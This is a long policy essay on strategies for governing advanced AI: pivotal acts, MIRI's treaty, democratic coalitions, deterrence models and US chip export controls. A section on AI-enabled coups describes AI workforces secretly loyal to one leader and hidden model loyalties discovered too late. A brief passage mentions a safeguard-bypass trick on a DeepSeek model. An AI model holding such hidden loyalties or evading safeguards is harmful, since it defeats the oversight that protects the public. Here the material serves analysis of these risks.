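Critch proposes reaching the same outcome through several institutions rather than one. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each did a part, with some designing the devices and others installing them in their own jurisdictions.

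He argues that the distributed route is safer because the world changes piece by piece, and easier because no laboratory has to recruit people willing to attack their competitors or frighten everyone else in the meantime. He admits that it requires solving many coordination problems and does not predict that humanity will solve them.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded that this was any gentler. He asked who would run the network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He thought Critch's version sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He had chosen the phrase about burning GPUs because it was frank about how frightening such plans are.

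He is right that a system that can switch off computers anywhere is coercive whoever builds it. But if several states share the work, a state that doubts the plan can refuse to install its part, and the others can learn from an early mistake before the system covers the world. One developer acting in secret gives nobody that chance. Even when the work is shared, the people whose computers get switched off may have had no say.

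Yudkowsky also considered the distributed version impossible in practice. He suggested that Critch's supporters, if they wanted to show otherwise, start with the much simpler task of banning gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more transmissible or more deadly. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the same comparison in more detail. He argued that these experiments still have not been banned, despite plenty of ideas for regulating them and alarming demonstrations of what they can do. Wentworth acknowledged that the analogy is imperfect, but thought the differences made AI harder to regulate, because people know what a plague looks like and no giant industry depends on gain-of-function research.

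One reply was that nobody in 1945 could have said exactly how governments would avoid destroying the world with nuclear weapons, yet so far they have. The Baruch Plan gives some support to each side, since Hiroshima quickly changed American policy but did not lead to an agreement.

Some defenders deny that a pivotal act has to be unilateral. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, complains that many people hear the phrase as a plan to take over the world with AGI, and offers an example without "a Monolithic Control Structure". Another participant argued that a conventional moratorium would itself be a pivotal act if it actually helped. Arbital's definition allows for this, since it lists a world government that monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case. These defenders seem right about the definition, but that doesn't save the fifth step, which says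 that one developer must act. Critch objects to that claim.

### Where the disagreement lies

Critch and Yudkowsky agree on the first two steps, and Critch thinks Yudkowsky is right that no weak AI could stop all other developers. Critch takes this as a reason not to want any single actor to try. They disagree about the third step, the claim that governments and other institutions will be too slow.

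Wentworth argued that showing a unilateral plan causes problems isn't enough to reject it, because the plan might still reduce the risk of extinction more than the alternative would. He thought that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, even after accounting for hostile reactions.

A small calculation shows what this depends on. Let $r$ be the chance that institutions stop dangerous AI in time if no laboratory plans a pivotal act. Let $r'$ be the lower chance if one does, since its plan breeds distrust and speeds up the race. Let $x$ be the chance that the laboratory succeeds where institutions have failed. Planning the act reduces the risk only if

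$$r' + (1-r')x > r.$$

With invented values of $r=20\%$ and $r'=10\%$, the plan's chance of success, $x$, has to exceed about 11%. To succeed, the laboratory must align its AI, keep its plan secret and finish in time. If each of these has a 50% chance given the ones before, $x$ is 12.5%, just above the threshold. At 40% each, $x$ is 6.4%, which is too low. If $r$ is only 1%, even a poor plan looks better than none. The calculation overstates the case for the plan because it leaves out the chance that a failed attempt causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened.

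Yudkowsky's low estimate of $r$ supports the pivotal act, but his deep pessimism about alignment makes $x$ tiny. Someone who holds both views has no strong reason to prefer the laboratory to the government, and even a slight change in either view could decide which one they prefer.

A milder defence of pivotal acts is that people should be free to discuss them. If there is even a 10% chance that one will be necessary, making the subject taboo would leave everyone unprepared for that case. One critic put the chance that such an act would be the solution at more like 2% to 5%. The defence seems fair whichever number is right, but it covers only open discussion by researchers, not a laboratory quietly making preparations.

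People also disagree about whether safety comes from single events. In the discussion under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one critic points out that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of protection rather than one heroic intervention. A defender answers that AGI is a new kind of event, and that no smooth process will lead to a good future unless somebody deliberately takes a major step. Both could be true, since governments could take a major step together and then rely on many layers of protection to make it last.

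### MIRI turns to governments

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 because it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about policy, as Harlan (2024) explains in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*. In the terms used above, $x$ had fallen and $r$ had risen. MIRI (2024) then described its objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

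The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in 2025, along with an early version of a treaty. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI says that members of Congress, among others, had asked for concrete proposals, and admits that its staff are not policy experts. In November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the full version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

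They explain why smaller measures would not be enough. If only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years. The first two steps of the argument for a pivotal act use the same reasoning, but with a developer instead of governments.

The agreement's main limit is on training computation. It would prohibit any training run above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives a lower limit of $10^{23}$ operations for further training of an existing model. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, and developers had trained roughly thirty such models by 2025. Any new model would have to use less than a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4. People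 could keep using existing models.

To check compliance, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Countries would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about half a million dollars' worth in 2025, into monitored facilities and track new chips from the factory onwards. Chips are suited to this kind of monitoring because a handful of companies control the supply. One company, ASML, makes all the machines used to produce the most advanced chips.

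The agreement would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues call controversial and normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{25}$ operations today would fit under the $10^{24}$ ceiling in a little over two years ($\ln 10/\ln 3 \approx 2.1$). Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and nobody could or should monitor them all. The ban would therefore cover research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, but allow narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

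An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would govern by unanimous consent, and a technical body would carry out inspections and update the definitions. A country could leave after twelve months' notice, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success over many years and the world had strong controls on misuse.

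Members would first use diplomacy, export controls and sanctions against violators and countries outside the agreement. They could use force only in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives, and they would have to limit it, explain it publicly and submit it to the council for review.

### What MIRI conceded

The largest concession is about who should act. Scher and colleagues warn that if a private company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. The same warning applies to a pivotal act that goes to plan. They also hope governments will change course once leaders understand the danger, and MIRI suggests that a crisis or near miss might bring this about. Critch made a similar argument in 2022, although he expected developers to supply the evidence by showing outsiders what their systems could do.

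MIRI has conceded much less about the problem itself. *AGI Ruin* argued that restraint only buys time unless progress in both hardware and software halts worldwide. The draft agreement attempts to write such a halt into law. It does not rely on persuasion alone or rule out force. Abecassis, one of its authors, describes the coalition as a defensive military one and compares it to alliances that former enemies formed against a common threat.

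MIRI's paper says outright that governments lack the political will, and the version that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published under the same title the following July repeats this. MIRI's proposed path begins with a much smaller step, a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. President Trump's rejection of global AI rules in November 2026 suggests that Yudkowsky's third step was not foolish, even if his conclusion was.

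The agreement would rest on consent between the United States and China, since each could block any decision of the council. Each could apparently also block a finding that it had cheated, the kind of veto Baruch refused to accept in 1946. Any other country could join on terms those two governments control, or stay out and risk sanctions and, as a last resort, force, under rules it never accepted. For those countries, the United States and China would still be setting the rules unilaterally, as a bloc.

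## A state or coalition winning first and writing the rules afterwards

A group of democratic countries might try to get so far ahead in AI that it can write the rules and let others join on its terms. Supporters think agreement with a rival such as China will come more easily, or matter less, once the group has a commanding lead. As with a pivotal act, the winner would act first and seek agreement later. But governments would take part openly and rely mainly on control over chips rather than a secret attack.

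Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for winning first in his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival is at stake in the race for it. He argues that billions of automated scientists could do decades of military research very quickly. His example of such a technological lead is the 1991 Gulf War, which Iraq lost even though it had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops, tanks and guns as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead.

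Aschenbrenner also wanted a government project to build AGI, a coalition of democracies and a regime to stop the technology from spreading, according to an unsigned outline of *Situational Awareness*. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his forecasts two years later, as of May 2026, rates most of those about technology and infrastructure as correct or on track. But few of his political prescriptions had been followed. The laboratories had not merged, the democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition, and the United States had loosened its export controls.

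Amodei proposed a similar coalition as part of an "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Democracies would secure the chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and keep the necessary hardware from their adversaries. They would then offer the benefits to countries that supported them.

### From chips to rules

Amodei returned to the plan in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He imagines AI as a country of 100 million geniuses, which could put 10 million of them to work on military strategy, 10 million on weapons research and so on. A nation three years behind might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. The coalition he wants would work roughly as follows:

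1. Members freely share advanced chips, and the machines that make them, with each other and deny them to adversaries.
2. The shortage slows the adversaries down, so the coalition's lead in AI grows.
3. Members share the economic and medical benefits, coordinate their safety rules and defend each other with AI.
4. Membership becomes more attractive and staying out becomes more costly.
5. Countries that are less naturally aligned with the founders join once they are prepared to meet the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression.

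Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. If it doesn't, he wants the coalition to contain and outcompete regimes that remain committed to repression. He says each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, but he doesn't specify how members would make joint decisions or who would judge whether an applicant met the standards. American companies design the most capable chips and build the leading models, so the United States would probably have the most influence.

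The terms would also be much harder for some countries than for others. A democracy with doubts about the coalition could join and change fairly little, while the Chinese government would have to give up methods it uses to stay in power.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published a month before Amodei's essay, argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they act soon. It cites one estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and another that tighter controls would leave America with about eleven times the computing power of China's AI sector. Anthropic expects the advantage to compound, because more computing power also lets developers run more experiments and find better algorithms.

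Chinese developers have stayed close despite the shortage. Anthropic credits their talent but also says they smuggle chips, use American chips in foreign data centres and train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation.

Anthropic describes two versions of 2028. In the first, governments have closed these loopholes, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, with the lead growing. This lead attracts other countries, which buy American AI and join the coalition. This strengthens the coalition and gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In the second, governments have left the loopholes open and China is only a few months behind. China makes up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces, and it sells cheap AI abroad, especially in poorer countries.

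If capability doubles every four months, a 12-month lead would make the coalition eight times as capable as China, and a 24-month lead would make it 64 times as capable. Unless the lead kept growing, the coalition would have one or two years to write rules that China either accepts or can't overturn. That is enough time for negotiations as long as those of 1946, although those failed.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policy it recommends, and its paper doesn't mention this interest. It asks the US government to tighten chip controls, punish distillation and promote exports of American AI. These measures would weaken its Chinese competitors, make its models harder to copy and help it sell abroad. It hopes for a future in which Chinese AI companies have few customers outside a small group of autocracies.

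The argument may still be right despite that interest, and some of the evidence comes from other sources. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But the most important claim, that better enforcement would produce a lead of one or two years, is a forecast by a company that would profit from the enforcement.

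### A joint project with allies

Amodei's coalition would leave private companies to build the models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) considers having the United States and its allies build them together in a public-private partnership. Belfield expects a frontier data centre to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030 if current trends continue, which hardly any company could afford. Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European countries could share the cost and contribute researchers, electricity and essential parts of the chip supply chain.

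Belfield compares this partnership with a private project and a purely national one. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, and thinks it is the least likely to provoke a race or a war. He thinks a national project would be better protected against theft, and that both alternatives are more feasible. The rankings are his own judgement, which he presents as a contribution to a debate.

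The partnership would start with a pilot. Governments would order the next generation of chips in advance and train one model under strict testing, then decide every year or two whether to pay for something larger. People in member countries could use the model online, or licensed organisations in each country could run copies of it. Belfield compares the second arrangement to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations.

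If the pilot went well, the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects by controlling who got chips. Manufacturers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps to nobody else. When the partnership moved on to newer chips, it would pass the old ones to licensed companies and public agencies. A private company couldn't get the hardware to train a frontier model, though no law would forbid it to train one. The company could join the partnership, train smaller models or build on the partnership's models. The coalition would be using its control of the chip supply on its own companies as well as on China.

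Belfield admits that this might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one, limit experimentation and require strong oversight by Congress and the courts. He replies that training costs are already concentrating the industry among a few developers.

Belfield considers majority voting and consensus for the partnership, but expects the US government to make the final decisions after notifying or consulting its allies. The allies' real power would be the threat to leave and take their money and resources with them. They could even threaten to start a rival project, since Dutch, Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean companies make things the United States needs. But the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence against China, and Belfield doubts that anyone else could replace it in that role. A junior partner's rights may also be worth little once the senior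 partner no longer needs its help, as Britain found in 1946 when the United States stopped sharing nuclear weapons research with it.

Belfield would leave China out of the joint project because he considers the risk of theft too high. He still thinks a joint project would frighten China less than a national one, because the United States would find it hard to hide a large training run from its partners or to persuade them all to support a surprise attack in secret. The partnership could also show China edited versions of its safety tests.

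### Winning the race and losing control

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, called the strategy the "entente delusion" in 2024, arguing that the winner wouldn't know how to control its superintelligent AI.

Supporters answer that a comfortable lead would let the leader slow down and make its AI safe. Anthropic argues that when American and Chinese developers are close, companies feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, says in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that companies are already cutting corners under competitive pressure. A 12-month lead would be long enough for four to six of the 60-to-90-day waits that Amodei wants between models.

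This is a reasonable answer if a year is enough. But the coalition will face the same pressure to hurry until it has built that lead. A lead over China also doesn't slow the race among American companies, which are only a few months apart. Amodei would deal with that race through laws that require outside tests of powerful models and allow the government to block unsafe ones. Belfield's partnership would deal with it by leaving only one frontier project.

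Neither helps much if learning to control superintelligence takes ten years. A coalition that discovered this with a one-year lead would need China to agree to wait, after the coalition had spent years trying to hold China back.

### Sabotage by the country that is losing

China might try to wreck the coalition's AI before the coalition wins. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this possibility. They expected rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, using anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

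If they are right, trying to win first may be self-defeating. Sabotage would only have to set the coalition's AI industry back by a year to cancel a 12-month lead.

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in Kreps and colleagues' volume, explains why such attacks are hard to deter. The American nuclear arsenal probably discourages a large missile attack on data centres. It does much less to discourage hacking, assassination or quiet sabotage, especially when the attacker expects to escape detection. Threatening to damage China's AI industry in return may not work either, because a country that is losing the race might gladly give up its own industry to cripple a better one.

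The coalition could protect its data centres, threaten retaliation or try to reassure China, but Mueller points out that these measures can conflict. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that countries might leave their AI facilities exposed so that rivals feel safe, but a country can't do that while also hardening them against attack. Leaving them exposed would also be difficult to arrange, because American AI is spread across several private companies with many duplicate facilities.

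China may also not want to attack. Mueller thinks it might let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy what it can, and put the technology to use faster than they do. In that case the coalition should worry more about espionage than about an attack. Its lead would also be shorter than planned, leaving it less time to write the rules.

James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the same volume, doubts that the lead would bring dominance. To overpower a country with a well-protected nuclear force, an attacker would have to destroy almost all its weapons at once or stop them all from arriving. Destroying them would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right in an operation nobody could test, and the defender could make that harder with submarines, mobile launchers and decoys. Even a perfect missile shield might not stop a small bomb smuggled in beforehand.

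Fearon uses North Korea to show how little a stronger state can achieve against one with nuclear weapons. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but the United States has not been able to coerce it into giving up its nuclear programme. Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example doesn't address this difficulty, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, a coalition two years ahead could offer China trade and technology, or refuse them, but it couldn't simply dictate terms.

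China might still feel unsafe. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe, and a leader who expected to become the medieval swordsman in Amodei's comparison might attack even if the danger was imaginary. Supporters of the strategy therefore risk provoking an attack when they describe the prize so vividly. Sarah Kreps, another contributor, argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main source of instability, and that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Brundage disagrees, because he thinks speed itself leads to accidents. A faster, more open race might reassure rivals about each other's weapons, but it would leave less time to make those systems safe.

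### Capture from within

A coalition of democracies could win the AI race and then stop being democratic. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a head of state, military official or AI company leader could use AI to seize power. Fearon, summarising their argument in Kreps and colleagues' volume, writes that such a person might build an AI workforce loyal only to them, perhaps in ways that are hard to detect, and give it control of armies of robots and drones.

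Coups normally need the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who can refuse to fire and officials who can refuse to process unlawful orders. AI that does their jobs removes this protection. Amodei makes the same point about drones and worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of the most capable systems. He notes that the East India Company took on some powers of a state.

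Amodei's remedies include banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. He suggests that a court or legal review panel could have the power to switch off such weapons elsewhere, or that developers could train them to respond to legitimate oversight. He would also give anyone facing government action a right to AI as capable as the government's own.

These proposals are sensible, but Congress would have to pass many of them before the systems arrived, and Amodei complains that Congress takes years to act. An off switch also helps only if the judges know when to use it, and they may discover an AI's secret loyalty too late.

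Belfield also argues that a project involving several governments is harder for one person to misuse. But the allies could act as a check only if they had the right to inspect the models and the power to stop them from running. Governments that Washington merely consults may not notice a hidden loyalty in a model, or be able to do anything about it. A larger lead over the rest of the world also makes capture of the project more dangerous, since nobody outside the coalition would have AI good enough to resist.

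### RAND's model of the race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when two countries would choose to race. In their model, each country picks either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less priority to safety, without knowing the other's choice. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to build it receives $A$ and the other receives $B$, where $A$ is larger than $B$ if being first is an advantage.

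If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to $x$. Accelerated development by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by $c$, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to $1-x$. The value of this gain is

$$g=(0.5-x)(A-B).$$

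If $g$ is greater than $c$, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither accelerated. Invented values of $A=100$, $B=40$, $x=0.2$ and $c=10$ make $g=18$ and give these payoffs, with country 1's first:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 70, 70 | 42, 78 |
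| Country 1: accelerated | 78, 42 | 60, 60 |

Both countries accelerate and get 60, although they could have had 70.

Now suppose both countries come to believe that they would each lose 30 in the catastrophe instead of 10. A country that accelerates alone then gets only 58, so it has no reason to abandon a shared baseline worth 70. This is a coordination game in which mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual racing, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 40 by accelerating too and only 22 by holding back.

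Whether a country holds back therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do. If $q$ is its confidence that the rival will keep to the baseline, restraint is the better choice only when $q>g/c$, here above 60%. Greater fear of AI lowers that threshold but isn't enough to produce restraint without trust or inspection. Abraham and colleagues stress the need for ways to verify what the other side is doing.

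They also study a version that unfolds over many rounds. In each round there is a probability $p$ that nobody reaches AGI, in which case both countries collect a smaller return on their current technology. Suppose they agree to hold back, and each threatens to race for good if the other cheats. Let the return be $C$ when both hold back, $D$ when both race and $F$ for a country that races alone. After some rearranging, the agreement survives if

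$$c+\frac{p}{1-p}(C-D)>(1-p)g+p(F-D).$$

With the original $c=10$ and $g=18$, and invented returns of $C=2$, $D=1$ and $F=4$, the agreement survives if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each round, because the left side is 11 and the right side is 10.5. At 70% it fails, because the left side is about 10.4 and the right side is 13.5. Countries that expect AGI very soon have little future cooperation to lose by cheating. If Anthropic is right that transformative AI will arrive by 2028, an agreement based on this kind of threat may already be hard to sustain.

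In the model, the two countries are equally placed and see the risks in the same way. The coalition strategy is meant to make them unequal, and a small extension of the model supports it on this point. Suppose the coalition is so far ahead that accelerating raises its chance of being first only from 90% to 95%. With $A-B=60$, the expected gain is 3, much less than the 10 lost by accelerating. A secure leader would have good reason to slow down. A rival with hardly any chance of winning would also have less reason to race, though it might find sabotage more attractive.

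### Promises to share the winnings

The coalition's policies would also change $B$, the value of coming second. Making life harder for countries that stay out lowers $B$. If it falls from 40 to 10 in the original example, $g$ rises from 18 to 27 and the race becomes more tempting. Sharing the benefits raises $B$. If the loser could count on 70, $g$ would fall to 9, just below the cost of 10, and mutual restraint would become stable.

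Amodei's coalition would reward members and put outsiders at a greater disadvantage. China may never meet the conditions for membership, so its leaders would probably expect it to be treated as an outsider. In this model, a policy meant to press China to cooperate gives it another reason to accelerate.

A promise to also share the benefits with China would help only if China believed it. Once the coalition had won, it would need others' cooperation less and have more to gain by keeping them for itself. Mueller notes that states abandon peace agreements and cut off trade, and that good intentions can turn bad. He thinks rewards work best when they continue as long as the other side behaves well and when neither side gains much by breaking the deal.

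The leader could make its promise more credible by giving up some control before it wins. *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, rejects the idea that superintelligence must make one country an untouchable hegemon. It proposes that the leader share with rivals the benefits of the most capable systems, and even some power over those systems. Running copies of a model in other countries, as in one version of Belfield's partnership, would be a modest start, because a government that already had a copy would be harder to cut off than one waiting for a future benefit.

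Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons makes the promise somewhat more believable for China. If AI can't remove China's ability to retaliate, the winner will still have to bargain with China. The Netherlands and Taiwan have some protection because the coalition needs their companies to make chips.

Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a place in the chip supply chain would be in the weakest position. Belfield sets out the case that everyone bears some of the risk from AI and so should share in its benefits, but he says the bargaining power of poorer countries needs further research. Until they have bargaining power, they would depend on the winner's generosity.

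## American chip export controls and the allies asked to follow them

Since October 2022, the United States has used its position in the chip supply chain to limit who can get the hardware for advanced AI. Plans for a winning coalition of democracies depend on this kind of control, and the American rules are the closest thing to a test of it. They apply to factories in Taiwan and data centres in Malaysia as well as exporters in California. A few allies have adopted similar rules, while others have mostly had to adjust to American decisions.

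### How the controls reach a factory abroad

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the controls on 7 October 2022. Exporters need a licence from BIS before they send a listed item to a listed destination or user, and BIS can refuse. Converge Digest's *Summary of new U.S. multilateral controls on advanced semiconductors* (2022) goes through them item by item. They apply at several points in the supply chain:

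1. **Chips.** Exporters need a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, or computers that contain them.
2. **Supercomputers.** They also need one for items destined for a Chinese supercomputer.
3. **Factories.** The same goes for items destined for Chinese plants that make advanced chips, such as logic chips of 16 nanometres or below with modern transistor designs, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. BIS presumes it will refuse if the plant is Chinese-owned and decides case by case if a multinational owns it.
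4. **People.** Americans need a licence to help those plants develop or make chips.

These controls would have achieved little if they covered only goods shipped from the United States, because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. The foreign direct product rule deals with this by applying American law to a foreign-made item if certain American technology or software was used directly to make it, or if it came from a plant whose essential equipment is a product of American technology.

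If a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip and orders it from a Taiwanese factory that uses American machines, the factory needs a licence from Washington before it can ship the chip to China. This applies even if no American company is a party to the contract and the chip never enters the United States. The factory has good reason to obey, because the United States could cut off the American spare parts and software it also needs. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) counts two new versions of this rule and one expanded version in the October package, and expects them to be expensive to enforce.

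BIS justified the controls on grounds of American national security. Its head, Alan Estevez, wanted to keep sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services. A colleague added that China used supercomputers to monitor its own citizens, and that American leadership was about values too. Neither official claimed to act for humanity, so their claims were more modest than those AI developers usually make about themselves.

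BIS at first defined the restricted chips partly by how fast they exchanged data with each other, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. BIS responded in October 2023 by switching to performance density, which is roughly a chip's computing power relative to its size. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries to stop companies from sending chips to China indirectly.

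BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is $989 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800$. BIS later used TPP to ration chips among countries.

### What the Netherlands and Japan agreed to

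The United States imposed the October 2022 controls unilaterally. According to Mondaq's 2022 analysis, their long-term effect would depend greatly on whether the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted something similar. The Netherlands and Japan mattered most for chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML already could not sell China its most advanced machines, because its government had withheld the export licence since 2019 after American lobbying. But ASML's older immersion machines can also make fairly advanced chips, though this takes more steps. Japan's Nikon makes immersion machines too, and Tokyo Electron makes equipment for coating and etching silicon wafers. If these companies had kept selling, American manufacturers would have lost Chinese customers and China would still have had much of the equipment it wanted.

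The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it, so its exact terms are unknown. Each ally then wrote its own rule. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion machines in September. Neither rule named China, and each ally kept the power to decide on licences, which gave it some control over how strict the policy was in practice.

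The United States and its allies influenced each other's controls. According to Mondaq's 2023 article, BIS apparently added some equipment to its controls that October to match the Dutch and Japanese lists. But BIS also claimed authority over some older ASML machines outside the Dutch rule because they contained American parts. The Dutch government later took over the licensing of those machines.

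In December 2024, BIS issued *BIS's Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing (2024)*.

In 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought more foreign-made chipmaking equipment under American law. It also added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce strengthens export controls on advanced computing* (2024) explains. BIS exempted equipment exported from certain countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which had comparable controls. An ally could therefore avoid American control of its equipment exports by adopting much of the American policy itself.

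### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before it left office, the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world's countries into tiers. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, but relaxed the requirement according to how much the US government trusted the buyer. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to the Allies' rationing system in the First World War.

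| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 allies and partners | Almost unrestricted |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | Licences likely up to a national cap |
| Bottom | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an arms embargo | Licences presumptively refused |

The cap for a middle-tier country was about 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Small orders were exempt, up to a limit that Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) puts at 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s.

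The ranking also applied to companies. Those based in the United States or a top-tier country could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and top-tier countries, and no more than 7% in any one other country. A middle-tier company could apply for a national authorisation, which allowed it more than six times as many chips as its entire country's quota. Without one, it had to compete with other companies in its country for the rest of that quota. An American cloud company could therefore find it easier than a Polish one to build a large data centre in Poland.

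The top tier of 18 countries included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, and 19 of NATO's 32 members were in the middle tier. Poland, which the United States had promised to defend in a war, was in the middle tier and could buy only a limited number of chips. Polish ministers objected, and the European Commission said it was concerned that the rule treated member states differently. The Commission argued that selling Europe chips without limits was in America's interest. BIS took public comments until 15 May 2025, the same day companies had to start complying.

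Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to second-tier status. The allies' complaints therefore seem to have had some influence. But Nvidia had also lobbied hard against the rule, and the new administration wanted to sell more American chips abroad, so it is difficult to tell how much the allies would have achieved alone.

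When BIS announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, it also warned in guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" American export law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A middle-tier country that disliked the conditions on American chips could therefore risk violating that law by using the main Chinese alternative.

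### Selling to China after all

The United States also repeatedly changed its rules on which chips China itself could buy. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the controls. It allowed the sales again in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from them. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that China could buy the much more powerful H200, which has the same computing power as the H100 and more memory.

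In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began considering applications to export the H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. BIS announced the change in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) and published the rule in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a technology vendor's blog post, lists a 25% tariff and a 50% cap on volume among the conditions. An independent laboratory would also test each shipment, and the BIS rule required applicants to list remote users based in China, Russia and several other countries.

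In September 2025 BIS also extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. As part of a trade truce, a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. Beijing suspended new restrictions of its own on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, so China evidently controls a critical supply too.

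Each decision may have made sense as part of a bargain with Beijing, but together they put allies in an awkward position. The United States had asked the Netherlands to give up sales of older chipmaking machines to China for security reasons. It was now allowing sales of powerful AI chips to China in exchange for a share of the proceeds, so an ally with doubts about the policy could reasonably ask how serious the danger was.

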